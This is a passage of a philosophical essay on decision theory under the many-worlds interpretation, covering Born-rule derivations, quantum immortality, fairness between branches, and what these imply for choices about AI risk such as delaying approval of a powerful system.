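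The examples so far are about Alice's own successors, but people who worry about the long-run future mostly care about strangers. Greaves allows for this by attaching the weight to whole branches instead of persons. The swapping argument works just as well if the prize is the survival of a distant city. Branching indifference is harder to extend, since an impartial person could think that splitting a populated world creates more people and so more value, though she would still have to say how many people it creates.

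### Reasons to follow the axioms

Mallah thinks the proof assumes its conclusion. Wallace says that when the erasure only scatters the information, Alice can ignore the difference between the final states because she does not care about the scattered particles. But she does care how much each branch counts, and the proof has not ruled out that this depends on those particles, even if she does not care about them for their own sake.

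Mallah makes a similar objection to Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency. In his example, Bob can either inherit $1 million or split into two copies who inherit $500,000 each. Bob would rather have $1 million than $500,000, but he might reasonably choose to split because there would be more of him to enjoy the money. Mallah believes the axiom would forbid this choice.

The example seems to bear more on branching indifference, since Bob prefers to have more successors. It also differs from quantum branching in an important way, because copying Bob makes two bodies out of one, but the total weight stays the same when a branch splits. Mallah answers that adopting an axiom that makes sense only if something stays constant almost amounts to choosing branch weight in advance, because weight is one of the few things that stay constant. He imagines a universe whose laws let the total weight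 grow or shrink at different rates in different branches. He says people there could still make sensible choices if they knew how much consciousness each branch contained, but they would violate Wallace's axioms.

Wallace could accept much of this. He argued in his 2005 paper that the proof depends on special features of quantum mechanics, and that rational choice would be impossible in some other branching universes. Mallah's universe shows that the axioms are not truths of pure reason. To refute the proof for our universe, Mallah would need to define a rival measure, which he has not yet done.

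Adlam and Barandes ask the more basic question of why Alice should be rational in Wallace's sense at all. The usual answer, that rational people are more likely to succeed, is circular here because the proof is supposed to define what "likely" means in a branching world. In some branches, people will do the opposite of what is sensible and flourish anyway. Adlam and Barandes call them "Costanza agents", after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, and argue that nobody can yet dismiss them as improbable.

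One also can't threaten Alice with a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Wallace's supporters say that anyone who departs from the Born rule is open to one. Adlam and Barandes reply that the loss is not guaranteed, because in some freakish branches the bookmaker fails to collect.

Greaves partly answers this by saying that Alice is dividing her concern among people who will all exist, rather than trying to make her own success likely. Alice does care about the branches with lucky fools and hapless bookmakers, but very little, because they have so little weight. This still leaves the question of why concern should follow weight, and there Greaves appeals to her basic principle.

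Adlam and Barandes reject principles of that sort. They say that a sceptic can decline to adopt one, and that it would be odd for a basic rule of reason to refer to amplitudes when most possible worlds contain none. They also worry that if scientists may lay down such rules at will, no theory could ever be rejected in favour of another.

The philosopher David Papineau had already argued that this applies a double standard. Suppose a biased coin in a single world has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. It is hard to explain why we should bet on heads, because the coin may land tails, and saying that heads is more likely only repeats that its chance is 0.9. If nobody can give a deeper reason for letting ordinary chances guide us, it is unfair to demand one for branch weights.

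### Whether experiments could support many-worlds

The argument could also fail if many-worlds undermines the experimental evidence for quantum mechanics. Nobody would then have good reason to think that branches exist, or to ask how to act among them.

In *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, the philosopher Emily Adlam (2015) argues that no result that many-worlds and its rivals all allow can count in favour of many-worlds. She imagines a man who knows that he is about to be duplicated, with each copy waking in a different place. When one copy looks around, he learns where he is but nothing new about what the world contains. On many-worlds, a physicist who reads a detector is in the same position, since she already knew that someone would see each result. The argument depends on the principle that learning only where you are should never change your beliefs about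 what the world is like.

One can reject the principle, but Adlam finds the alternatives unattractive. Some favour a theory merely because it implies a great many copies of you. Others use branch weights to avoid this, but she thinks they have a related problem when the number of copies changes.

Greaves had suggested a possible solution. If Alice cares about branches by weight, this also determines which bets she will accept before an experiment. Someone could then get her to accept a series of bets that loses money in every branch, unless she revises her confidence in the theory by the usual rules of probability. So the caring measure might play the same role in testing theories that chance plays in a single world. Greaves presents this as a conjecture, and admits that the argument does not work against someone who refuses to revise her beliefs at all.

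Baxter replies to Adlam and Barandes in *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (October 2026). He adds the Born rule to many-worlds as a law instead of trying to rescue Deutsch's proof, and defends this against the objection that there is nothing for the probabilities to be about.

Baxter illustrates this with a dealer who shuffles four aces and gives one to each of four players. Somebody is certain to get the ace of spades, yet each player has a probability of ¼ of getting it. In the same way, he says, every measurement result is certain to exist, but the probabilities concern which result a later observer sees. Baxter concedes that the players are already four people before the deal, whereas Alice is only one person before the split. He argues that probability does not require the people to be separate beforehand, and that the later observers can all be continuations of the same Alice.

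Adlam and Barandes compare a fundamental law about branches to an axiom that tables and chairs must be yellow, since neither branches nor chairs are fundamental. Baxter replies that the quantum state already fixes the weights, and the new law only interprets them as probabilities. Branches have fuzzy boundaries, but so do chairs, which we can still weigh. The new law is assumed rather than derived, but collapse theories also assume the Born rule.

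He also has a good answer to Adlam and Barandes's claim that the vast majority of branches do not fit the Born rule. As with the 1,000 electrons, the sequences that fit the rule are rare but hold nearly all the weight. So the claim is true only if we count each sequence equally, and Adlam and Barandes themselves say that counting branches makes no sense.

Baxter makes a good case that the Born rule is coherent as a postulate, but whether we are entitled to postulate it is still disputed. The comparison with collapse will not persuade people who, like Adlam, think that chance in a single world has a connection with truth that branch weights lack.

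His law also doesn't cover extinction, because it assigns probabilities to what later observers will find, and a branch in which everybody has died has no later observers. The caring measure avoids this gap if weight attaches to whole branches, because a person today can care about a branch even if she has no successor in it.

### Decisions about AI

Suppose that a government must either approve a powerful AI system now or require another year of tests. It is unsure how good the design is. If the design is good, immediate approval leads to catastrophe in 0.02 of the weight; if it is poor, in 0.2. The government gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, so the expected weight of catastrophe is

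0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11

Testing would halve this to 0.055. Suppose a future without catastrophe scores 100, a catastrophe scores 0, and the year's delay subtracts 3.

| Option | Expected weight of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0.11 | 89 |
| Test for a year | 0.055 | 94.5 − 3 = 91.5 |

The government should test. In a single world, 0.02 and 0.2 would be chances instead of weights, and every other number in the calculation would be the same. If the delay subtracted 6 points instead of 3, approval would score half a point higher than testing on both views. So if Deutsch, Wallace and Greaves are right, a person who comes to believe in many-worlds has no reason to become bolder or more cautious about AI. It doesn't matter here whether weights are really probabilities, as long as they play the same part in the decision.

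The result does depend on the axioms, and for choices about the far future the weakest of them may be dominance. The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out that some people want variety among their successors. Wallace does not share the feeling. He compares it to tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets your last piece of chocolate, though you would choose Alice if you had to pick. What you value there, he says, is that the procedure was fair, and you can include this in the description of the outcome without giving up dominance. (The philosopher Huw Price has pressed a related worry about fairness between the branches themselves.)

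Wallace admits that his replies do not cover every case. At a discussion in Oxford, someone described an agent who must choose which of two civilisations to start on a newly habitable planet. She might think one slightly better and still want some branches to contain the other. Wallace sets such cases aside as contrived and remote from everyday decisions, which is reasonable for bets on atoms. But people who hope that AI will shape civilisation for millions of years may face a choice like hers. If they share her taste for variety, they have a reason to let a quantum measurement decide, which they would not have if there were only one world.

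## Survival in some branches as a comfort about AI

If branches matter in proportion to their weight, a future in which humanity survives AI in branches with 1% of the total weight is nearly as bad as one in which it dies out in every branch. Some people who believe in many-worlds find that 1% much more comforting than this. They reason that the survivors will be fine and that the other branches will contain nobody to regret anything.

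Philosophers have looked much more closely at a similar argument about individuals. According to this argument, anyone who believes in many-worlds should always expect to survive, because she can never find herself in a branch where she is dead.

### The cat's expectations

This argument is usually called quantum suicide, a thought experiment about what many-worlds implies. The physicist Euan Squires mentioned it in his 1986 book, *The Mystery of the Quantum World*, and the cosmologist Max Tegmark made it widely known in 1997. The subject can be Schrödinger's cat, which lives in half the branches, by weight, and dies in the other half. Suppose the poison works too fast for the cat to notice anything.

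1. The cat is certain to have a successor, in the branch where the vial stays intact.
2. In the other branch, it will have no experiences at all.
3. The cat should expect only those experiences that a successor of its own will have.
4. So the cat should be certain that it will survive.

In a single world, step 1 would be false, because the vial might break and leave no living cat anywhere. Under many-worlds, the reasoning is the same even if the surviving branch has a weight of one in a million. Quantum immortality extends the argument to every danger. However ill or unlucky a person is, she supposedly survives in some branch, so she should expect to live forever.

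David Lewis defended this reasoning in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture he gave less than four months before his death in 2001 and which was published in 2004. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces the idea to a magazine story Lewis read around 1960. In the story, a company claims to sell travel by matter transmitter, but it actually creates a duplicate of each customer at the destination and kills the original. Lewis did not find this very wicked, as long as the killing was painless. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote in a letter. "Who needs two?" He thought a customer should look forward to arriving, since the original will have no further experiences.

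This need not conflict with the philosopher's remark that people want to live themselves, and don't merely want somebody in some world to live. His other worlds contain only counterparts of you, whereas the survivor in a branch has your past and remembers being you.

Lewis meant the argument as a warning. His rule is to ignore the branches where you die and divide your expectations among the rest by weight, and most of the rest may be unpleasant. Suppose the poison kills the cat in branches with 0.5 of the total weight, cripples it in 0.4 and leaves it unharmed in 0.1. The cat should then expect to be crippled with a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 80%. With more dangers, the injuries add up, and the cat should never expect death to end them. Lewis concluded that we should expect to live forever in a worse and worse state, barely alive. By the same rule, we should expect to outlive everyone we love,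 because we can observe other people's deaths. Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, disputes the warning and argues for a more reassuring conclusion.

### Lost weight

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, argues that believers in quantum immortality confuse an amount of consciousness with a share of it. He assumes that the amount in a branch is proportional to the branch's weight. In the Schrödinger's cat experiment, the cat has an amount of 1 beforehand and 0.5 afterwards. All of the remaining 0.5 belongs to a living cat, so the living share is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Believers take this share for a guarantee of survival, even though the amount of consciousness has halved.

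The mistake is easy to make because an outcome's share and its amount differ only when someone dies. When a measurement kills nobody, the total stays at 1, so the two are equal.

Nothing physical passes between the branches, so the surviving cat's brain is exactly as it would have been if the other cat had lived. This counts against a believer who replies that the surviving branch takes over the consciousness that the other one loses. Mallah adds that if the surviving branch alone contained as much consciousness as there was before, a harmless measurement that left two living cats would have to double the total, even if it only measured the spin of an electron.

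He also considers deaths that take several minutes. During those minutes, branches with half of the total weight contain a dying creature, and nobody would call the experiment harmless. Afterward, the survivors are in the same physical state as if the deaths had been instantaneous. Since they gain nothing from slow deaths, it is hard to see how they could gain anything from instantaneous ones.

Mallah also argues that if we lived forever, almost all of our experience would come at enormous ages, so we should be astonished to find ourselves at an ordinary one. Tegmark had the same worry, and said that he ought to expect to be the oldest person on the planet. He avoided it by restricting the argument for survival to abrupt deaths, because awareness normally fades gradually. Mallah answers that a mind fading in one branch does nothing to preserve the weight of the others. The argument from age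 is less convincing than the one about lost weight, though, since even an immortal would be young at some point and could reason the same way then. Mallah accepts this, but thinks the reasoning would mislead only a tiny share of observers.

He considers the belief dangerous as well as false, because he knows of people who have thought about acting on it. The most common reason they did not was concern for the people they would leave behind.

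Papineau argued in 2003 that branching gives nobody a reason to risk death recklessly. If a future is valuable to me because it contains my experiences, he says, then a future without them is worse. He also denies that people care only about what they will experience, since a gardener can care what happens to his garden after he dies. A survivor can be sure afterwards that he is alive, but he says it is a mistake to apply that certainty to the earlier time, when survival had a weight of only 0.5.

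The physicist Sean Carroll also argues that someone who loses a dollar in one branch has little reason to be pleased that another self has won a million. Likewise, a survivor in another branch does not compensate the version of you who dies.

Wallace objects that if being unable to experience death were enough reason not to expect it, nobody should expect to die even if there were only one world. The blog post *Expecting Immortality* (2007) gives a related answer to step 3, which is that we may be able to have negative expectations about a branch, meaning that we don't expect any further experiences there.

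### Caring only about survivors

O'Brien (2025) defends quantum immortality in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. He doesn't claim to prove it. His targets are people like Carroll and Wallace, who want a theory with the quantum state and very little else, and he argues that they can't call the belief irrational without adding something to their theory. He relies on four premises:

- Survival consists in psychological continuity with some later person. There is no hidden essence that goes into one branch rather than another.
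- Death comes at the very moment of branching, so nobody is ever in a doomed branch wondering about her fate. O'Brien's example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything without warning.
- "What will happen?" and "In which futures will I find myself?" are different questions. The Born rule answers the first. The second takes it for granted that I have a successor, so branches without one are irrelevant to it.
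- Neither physics nor the axioms behind the Born rule forbid a person to care only about the second question where her own experiences are concerned.

He compares the second question to asking what kind of home you could give a child. You would ignore the futures in which you have no child, without denying that they might happen. He also replies to Wallace that a single world does not guarantee anyone a successor.

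O'Brien is right that the theorem on branch weights cannot settle this, because it takes as given which outcomes a person values. Wallace admits that he has no conclusive argument. But probably few people have the preference O'Brien describes. Someone who did would not care, for her own sake, whether she survived in branches with 0.99 of the total weight or 0.01. Mallah reports that whenever he discussed the matter with believers, they turned out to want more consciousness for themselves and had not noticed that they would lose some.

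Since O'Brien thinks there may be no fact about which attitude is rational, he asks which one people could live with. In his story, a society depends on a new kind of fusion reactor. Physicists discover that the reactors should trigger vacuum decay within about five minutes, though they have been running for more than twenty years. They conclude that many-worlds is true and that everyone alive is in one of the rare surviving branches. People are terrified at first, but this fades and they keep the reactors. O'Brien takes their calm as a sign of what humans would care about in the long run.

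The story leaves out nearly everyone, because if such a bubble forms every five minutes on average, the branches with survivors after one day have only about 10⁻¹²⁵ of the original weight. O'Brien accepts that almost all the successors are dead, and replies that the dead have no preferences. But the people who started the reactors did have preferences, and most of them would presumably have objected. The survivors' lack of worry is also poor evidence that the danger doesn't matter, since people who live beside volcanoes stop worrying after a while too.

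### Consolation and grief

In an online discussion of AI risk, one critic accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself. The critic argued that if many-worlds is true and there is any chance that advanced AI will go well, then it will go well in some branches. The survivors there will be happy, so the critic asked why we should worry about the branches that AI sterilises.

Another participant replied that this would be an argument against ever caring about your own death. By the same reasoning, you should accept a dollar for a five-in-six chance of being killed, since you would have the dollar in every branch where you survived. If a theory really implied this, we would have a reason to doubt it. Many-worlds doesn't imply it, because we can care about all our future branches in proportion to their weight, including those where we are dead.

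Even O'Brien's premises would not help the critic much. They cover only the value that people get from their own experiences, and he sets aside concern for loved ones. Parents who fear that AI will kill their children want the children to live, and the parents' own survival in another branch does not give them that. An AI catastrophe is also unlikely to be as sudden as vacuum decay, so many people in the doomed branches would have time to understand what was happening.

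AI might also leave people alive but miserable in some branches. If those branches outweigh the good ones, a person who ignores the branches where everyone dies should expect misery. Anyone who believed in quantum immortality would therefore have reason to fear AI more than other people do.

Someone else in the discussion pointed out that in most of the branches where humanity survives, people had to work to make AI safe. Suppose that careful work saves humanity in 0.03 of the total weight, and that the dangerous systems fail by a fluke in another 0.001. About 97% of the surviving weight is then in branches that needed the work. If people stopped working because they took comfort in the surviving branches, humanity would not survive in most of those branches.

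A different writer, who accepts many-worlds, thinks there is a decent chance that people very like us will live on for thousands of years in branches that separated from ours centuries ago. He agrees that they are people too, but this does little to reduce his sadness that everyone in our branch might die. His reaction is reasonable. Their survival would be good, but ours would be just as good, and their happiness would not make up for anyone's death here. We don't usually think a family's loss is smaller because a similar family in another country is doing well.

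Survival in some branches is more comforting to a person whose greatest fear is that humanity and everything it has made will disappear completely. She may prefer a certainty that humanity survives in 1% of the branches, by weight, to a 1% chance that it survives in all of them. But a forecaster's 1% credence in survival does not give her that certainty.

### What survivors should infer

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, James Miller and Alexey Turchin ask what people should conclude if they expected AI to kill everyone and then find themselves alive. The danger may always have been slight, or the survivors may have been extremely lucky. Miller devised the thought experiment, and Turchin wrote most of the discussion of possible solutions.

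In a thought experiment, a man guesses the tenth digit of pi, which he has never looked up, and goes to sleep. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins. He wakes up only if his guess was right or all seven coins land heads. The guess has a 0.1 probability of being right, and if it is right, it is right in every branch. The coins all land heads in branches with 1/128 of the total weight. In the case of AI, a right guess corresponds to the danger having been slight, and seven heads correspond to surviving by luck.

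So suppose that people start with a credence of 0.1 that the danger is slight and survival certain, and a credence of 0.9 that only 1/128 of the weight survives. By the ordinary rules of probability, survivors should have a credence that the danger was slight of

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/128) = 0.1 / 0.107 ≈ 0.93

If they believe in quantum immortality, they may say that they were bound to survive either way. The 1/128 then becomes 1, and they get

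(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

so they have learned nothing about the danger.

Miller and Turchin describe the first answer as the view from outside, which compares all the surviving copies of the man. The second answer follows him along his own path. His guess is probably wrong, and if it is, the coins are sure to save him.

Miller and Turchin find a paradox here. If the man is certain that he will wake up, and knows that he will then be 93% sure of his guess, it seems he should already be 93% sure before he goes to sleep. But going to sleep cannot improve a guess about pi. They see three ways out. He could give up on such probabilities or ignore quantum immortality, he could accept that he has a strange power to guess digits, or he could look for signs now of whatever will save him.

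The paradox disappears if he is not certain to wake up. His expected surviving weight is only 0.107, and his guess is wrong in all of the remaining 0.893. His credence before sleeping is the average over both parts:

0.107 × 0.93 + 0.893 × 0 ≈ 0.1

The survivors can be 93% sure that the guess was right, but this doesn't make the man any surer beforehand. Mallah's point about lost weight applies here too, because the man goes wrong only if he forgets the branches in which he dies.

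Miller and Turchin take the third way out seriously and call it "future anthropic shadow". The original anthropic shadow is a bias in our view of past risks, because nobody survives the worst catastrophes to observe them. In their version, a future catastrophe affects what we should expect to see today. For example, if cheap computing power leads to extinction, we might expect to be in a branch where a war over Taiwan or a chip shortage slows AI down. They admit that they haven't shown how later deaths could affect present weights. They also mention an estimate that Nvidia would make three million of its H100 AI chips in 2024, which does not suggest a shortage.

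The choice between 0.93 and 0.1 does not depend on this speculation. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, defends many-worlds against Lewis but denies that a survivor has gained evidence for it. Many-worlds guarantees that somebody survives, but the survivor has also learned that he himself survived, which was as improbable as it would have been in a single world. If so, survivors of AI should keep the 1/128 and arrive at 0.93.

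O'Brien replies that without hidden essences there is nobody else the survivor could have turned out to be, so the survivor has learned only that the survivor survived. He adds that Papineau's reasoning would also rule out a popular explanation of why the constants of physics suit life, which is that there are many universes and observers can exist only in the suitable ones. Mallah accepts that explanation but thinks the AI case is different. A single universe with random constants would probably have no observers at all, but billions of people lived before any AI catastrophe, whether or not many-worlds is true. If the danger was great, a smaller share of all human experience comes afterwards, so being alive afterwards is evidence that the danger was slight. This seems a better reason for 0.93 than O'Brien has for 0.1.

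The difference would matter a great deal to survivors considering whether to build a second system exactly as dangerous as the first. With a credence of 0.93 that the danger is slight, they would expect to survive again in about 0.93 of the weight, compared with only 0.107 if their credence were 0.1. They would probably have better evidence than survival alone, since they could check whether the first system was harmless or had tried to kill them and failed. The answer also depends on their original credence that the danger was slight. If it had been 0.001, survival would raise it only to about 0.11, and they should still think that the second system would probably kill them.

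## Fairness between branches and attitudes to risk

Under the caring measure, a person multiplies the value of each branch by its weight and adds up the results. Huw Price objects to both steps. If every outcome of a gamble happens, anyone who gambles gives good things to some real people and bad things to others. Most of us don't think the fairest distribution is always the one with the largest total.

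### The twin in the other ward

In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) imagines that a shark bites off his right leg. A hospital offers to make a mirror-image copy of his left leg and attach it. There is a small risk that he will lose the other leg or die under the anaesthetic, but the risk seems reasonable to accept. On the way to surgery, he learns that the surgeons will actually make a reversed copy of his whole body, cut off its one good leg and give the leg to him. His legless twin will wake up in another ward, and when he complains, the staff will show him the consent form that "he" signed.

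Price is much less happy with this operation. Being certain that he will be the one with two legs does not help, and he says it would not help to learn that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight.

Price uses what he calls the Credence-Existence Link to explain why the small risk did not trouble him in the first version. Before an ordinary operation, he is confident that the legless man will never exist, and nobody owes anything to a man who never exists. On many-worlds, the legless man certainly exists, so a branch's low weight can't excuse us in the same way. Greaves says there is "less of" a person in a low-weight branch, but Price can't see why his concern for somebody should depend on that if the person is fully real.

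Price also objects to summing, and this objection would apply even if all the weights were equal. Critics of utilitarianism have long complained that a sum allows small gains for many people to outweigh a terrible loss for one. In a standard example, a surgeon kills a healthy patient and uses his organs to save five others. Price suggests that someone who thinks of her successors as a group of people might refuse to let any of them fall below some baseline for the sake of modest gains to the rest. She might mind unequal good luck much less. She could happily buy a lottery ticket, because nearly all her successors would lose only the price of the ticket and one would certainly be rich.

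He also gives a counterexample to Wallace's dominance axiom. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 each to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Dominance favours the second will, which makes six children richer and none poorer, but many people would call it unjust.

The Bondi case is a misleading model of branching in one respect. The surgeons take the twin's leg, so his loss is the means to the other man's gain, as in the organ example. When an ordinary operation goes wrong in some branches, the anaesthetic kills the patients there, and their deaths do not benefit the patients who recover in other branches.

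A mass vaccination is a closer comparison. Suppose a health authority vaccinates ten million people, preventing 1,000 deaths, with a vaccine that kills one person in a million. The authority knows that about ten people will die of it. Most of us would still approve, but much less if the vaccine killed 900. So we already accept some harm to real people, and we care what share of the population is harmed. This suggests that Price is wrong to rest our tolerance of small risks entirely on the hope that there will be no victim, though it doesn't prove that branch weight matters in the way that numbers of people do.

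### Changing the values and keeping the weights

At a conference in 2007, Greaves replied that problems of fairness arise between different people, whereas all of Alice's successors are Alice. In that respect, branching is more like ordinary uncertainty than like dividing an inheritance.

Price answers that decision theory does not depend on who anyone will be. People on their deathbeds have preferences about a future they will not see, and the theory applies to these preferences as it does to any others. Price imagines dividing benefits among a group of children and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. He already knew that some child would have each of those lives, so the news gives him no reason to abandon an even-handed plan.

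Price's argument is stronger than Greaves's reply when the question is about the long-run future. Greaves's reply might apply to the citizens alive when a government takes a risk with AI, since each of them has successors in both good and bad branches, but it doesn't apply to people born later, who may exist in only one kind of branch.

Price also argues that Deutsch and Wallace's rule, "maximise the weighted sum", is itself a preference about the whole collection of branches. He thinks it would be irrational for someone with a different preference to follow it.

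Wallace responds by keeping the branch weights and changing the values assigned to outcomes. His theorem allows this because it derives the values from the agent's own choices. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), the best outcome under consideration scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The score of any outcome in between is the weight the best outcome would need before the agent gave up the intermediate outcome for a mixture of best and worst. If she holds on to a modest but secure life until the weight of a splendid one reaches 0.9, the modest life scores 0.9 for her. Someone else might score it at 0.4, and the theorem allows both scores.

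Price thinks it would be unconscionable to create a successor who dies in a plane crash so that another can spend a few days on a beach. According to *The MWI and Distributive Justice* (Papineau and Rowe, 2023), Wallace grants that this reaction may be reasonable, but says a traveller can express it by valuing the holiday less relative to the death. He adds that no choice of probabilities would treat all her successors equally unless she avoided risk altogether.

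In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris (2021), *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications*, Wallace considered a man who drives home drunk and arrives safely. On many-worlds, something terrible happened in other branches, and the man might decide to treat such outcomes as far worse than before. Wallace said his own view had not changed in this way. He thought that anyone who reasoned clearly about small risks of terrible outcomes should already have been very worried about them.

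He also said that if many-worlds is true, it was always true, so the probabilities people relied on were branch weights all along. This is less convincing, because if you discovered that the characters in a computer game had always been conscious, you would have to play differently from then on. Wallace accepts that people with a different view of where ethics comes from might revise their values a good deal.

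### One dose and two patients

Papineau and Rowe agree with Wallace about Price. They keep the usual weights and values but still find a case where a believer in many-worlds should act differently from everyone else.

Ann and Bill have a painful disease that lasts a year. Ann's pain scores 6 a week and Bill's scores 4. Each week there is one dose of a drug, which frees one of them from pain for that week. If Ann gets every dose, the drug relieves 52 × 6 = 312 units of pain. If Ann gets 60% of the doses and Bill 40%, it relieves

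0.6 × 52 × 6 + 0.4 × 52 × 4 = 270.4

Nearly everyone would share the doses anyway, because Bill deserves some relief too. Papineau and Rowe suppose that sharing adds 100 units of fairness, which makes sharing better by 58.4 units.

Now suppose that the pain lasts one week and there is a single dose. A doctor cannot divide it, but she could hold a lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance. The expected relief is

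0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2

compared with 6 if she gives the dose straight to Ann. Some philosophers think that the lottery is fair enough to be worth the loss. Papineau and Rowe disagree, provided that there is only one world. If Bill wins, Ann will have a week of severe pain, and it is no use telling her that she had a 60% chance. They compare her to someone with a 90% chance of winning £100 on a horse that then loses. The chance by itself did him no good.

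If many-worlds is true and the lottery is a quantum one, Ann gets the dose in 0.6 of the weight and Bill gets it in 0.4. The average relief is still 5.2, but the doctor has now shared real relief between them. If sharing is worth as much per week as in the first case, about 1.9 units, the lottery scores 7.1, more than the 6. Papineau and Rowe add that in practice the gain in fairness will sometimes be too small to make up for the lost relief.

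In comments published by the journal, one referee asked Papineau and Rowe which branches they had in mind. Since everything physically possible happens somewhere, the referee expected four kinds of branch: both patients get the drug, only Ann does, only Bill does, or neither does. If all the branches where Ann gets it have a total weight of 60% and all those where Bill gets it have 40%, the branches where both do are counted twice, and there seems to be no weight left for those where neither does. The referee wondered whether Ann and Bill might instead be two successors of one earlier person, Carol. But then two people would get drugs after the split, and the lottery would be an ordinary way of sharing.

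Papineau and Rowe rewrote the passage in response. In the published version, Ann and Bill both exist before the lottery, and each has a successor in both branches. The other two kinds of branch weaken the argument only slightly. Because there is only one dose, they require a fluke, such as a nurse dropping the vial. If that happens in branches with a total weight of 0.01, whatever the doctor decides, the 5.2 falls to about 5.15 and the 6 to 5.94.

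The question of who the successors are is harder. In the year-long case, the same Ann has good weeks and bad weeks. After the quantum lottery, one Ann has no pain and another is in constant pain, and the second can complain that the first's relief does not help her. Papineau and Rowe can reply that the Ann who enters the lottery has both of them in her future. So whether the lottery is fair depends on whether the doctor owes fairness to the one Ann before the split or to each Ann after it.

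The lottery also seems to violate Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency. In the branch where Bill wins, the doctor still has the dose, and if she considers only the two patients in front of her, she should give it to Ann. She should also give it to Ann in the branch where Ann wins. Since both of her later selves would choose Ann, the axiom requires her to skip the lottery. She can avoid this conclusion only if, when Bill wins, she still takes into account the Ann she helped in the other branch, which she can no longer reach, or counts keeping to a fair lottery as part of the outcome.

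### A safe course and a gamble

Suppose a government can keep AI on a slow, closely supervised course, which leads to a future worth 60 in every branch. It can instead let companies build the most powerful systems immediately, which leads to a future worth 100 in branches with 0.7 of the weight and to extinction, worth 0, in the other 0.3.

Expected value favours the gamble, but several other rules favour the safe course. The last two rules in the table come from the physicist Adrian Kent's *One world versus many* (2009).

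| Rule | Safe course | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 60 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 | Gamble |
| Expected square root of value | √60 ≈ 7.75 | 0.7 × √100 + 0.3 × √0 = 7.0 | Safe course |
| Worst case | 60 | 0 | Safe course |
| Unweighted average of the outcomes | 60 | (100 + 0)/2 = 50 | Safe course |
| Median branch, by weight | 60 | 100 | Gamble |
| Vote of the branches, by weight | 0.3 in favour | 0.7 in favour | Gamble |

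The unweighted average is the least reliable of these because it depends on counting branches. If somebody in the good branch measured an electron and split that branch in two, the average would rise to (100 + 100 + 0)/3 ≈ 67, and the government would have to change its AI policy because of that measurement.

Price avoids this problem with Outcome Egalitarianism, which gives every outcome that occurs the same kind of claim on our attention and assigns no numbers. But this makes it difficult to distinguish between options. The safe course is an idealisation, and in reality some freakish series of accidents would lead to extinction in a few branches even under the strictest supervision. Both options would then contain both extinction and a good future. The worst-case rule has the same difficulty, because the worst case would be 0 under either option.

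In the interview, Rob Wiblin raised a similar problem for absolute rules such as "never kill anyone", which everybody breaks in some branches. Wallace replied that such rules are already problematic in a single world, where any action has some tiny probability of accidentally killing someone.

A rule that ignores the worst 1% of branches, by weight, would avoid the difficulty. Kent describes a family of such rules, each of which ranks choices only by the outcome in the branch a fixed percentage of the way up from the worst. Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold proposed axioms of rationality that all these rules violate. Kent thinks it is dogmatic to call the rules irrational, since each is well defined and a person could have an intelligible reason for following it. For example, someone who goes by a vote of her successors knows that those successors will really exist and have preferences.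 He thinks the axioms are an abstract way to express a preference for averages.

Kent is right that the rules make sense, but they can be very insensitive to the weight of bad outcomes. For example, the gamble would still rank higher under the median rule if extinction had 0.49 of the weight.

The square-root rule responds to every change in weight and value. Its general form is

score = *w*₁ × √*v*₁ + *w*₂ × √*v*₂ + …

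where each *w* is a weight and each *v* is the value of a branch. Going from 0 to 60 adds 7.75 to a branch's score, and going from 60 to 100 adds only another 2.25. By this rule, the gamble is exactly as good as a certain future worth 49, because √49 = 7.

In a single world, each *w* is a probability, and someone who uses the formula is averse to risk. On many-worlds, the *w*s are the weights of branches that all exist, and using the same formula means disliking inequality between them. Wiblin compared this change to moving from classical utilitarianism to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The formula also fits Wallace's theorem, since √*v* can be the agent's value for a branch. A cautious person who comes to believe in many-worlds can therefore keep using the formula and make the same decision for a different reason.

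However, no rule of arithmetic requires someone to feel the same way about risk and inequality. She might be neutral about risk when only one outcome will be real, but dislike inequality between real people. She would then choose the gamble if she believed in a single world and the safe course if she believed in many.

Sean Carroll noticed this possibility during an interview with the philosopher Lara Buchak, quoted in the post *Inequality Penalty*. Buchak asked him to imagine a hundred possible future Seans. Either each gets $1 million, or 98 get $1 million, one gets nothing and one gets $20 million. The second option has a higher average, $1.18 million. Buchak thinks either choice is rational, because only one of the hundred will be the actual Sean, and he can decide how much weight to give the unluckiest. Carroll then realised that on many-worlds they could all be actual. He had always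 said that many-worlds makes no moral difference, and he wondered aloud whether this would change his life.

It apparently didn't. He later said that the analysis is exactly the same with branches as with probabilities. He added that none of the hundred would have a right to complain, since he was choosing for his own future selves. The people in the government's bad branches may have a better complaint, because many of them will have had no part in the decision.

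*Inequality Penalty* also suggests that concern about equality could be paralysing. If you toss a quantum coin and give a friend a present on heads, you make one version of your friend better off than the other, which may be wrong. Under the square-root rule, the present is still an improvement. If your friend starts at 100 and the present raises him to 144, his score rises from 10 to 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. Only someone who objects to the gap itself, even when it harms nobody, would have to withhold the present.

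### Risk-averse totalism

*The Multiverse and the Veil*, a talk by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, presents an argument that attitudes to risk and inequality must match, at least for a purely benevolent person.

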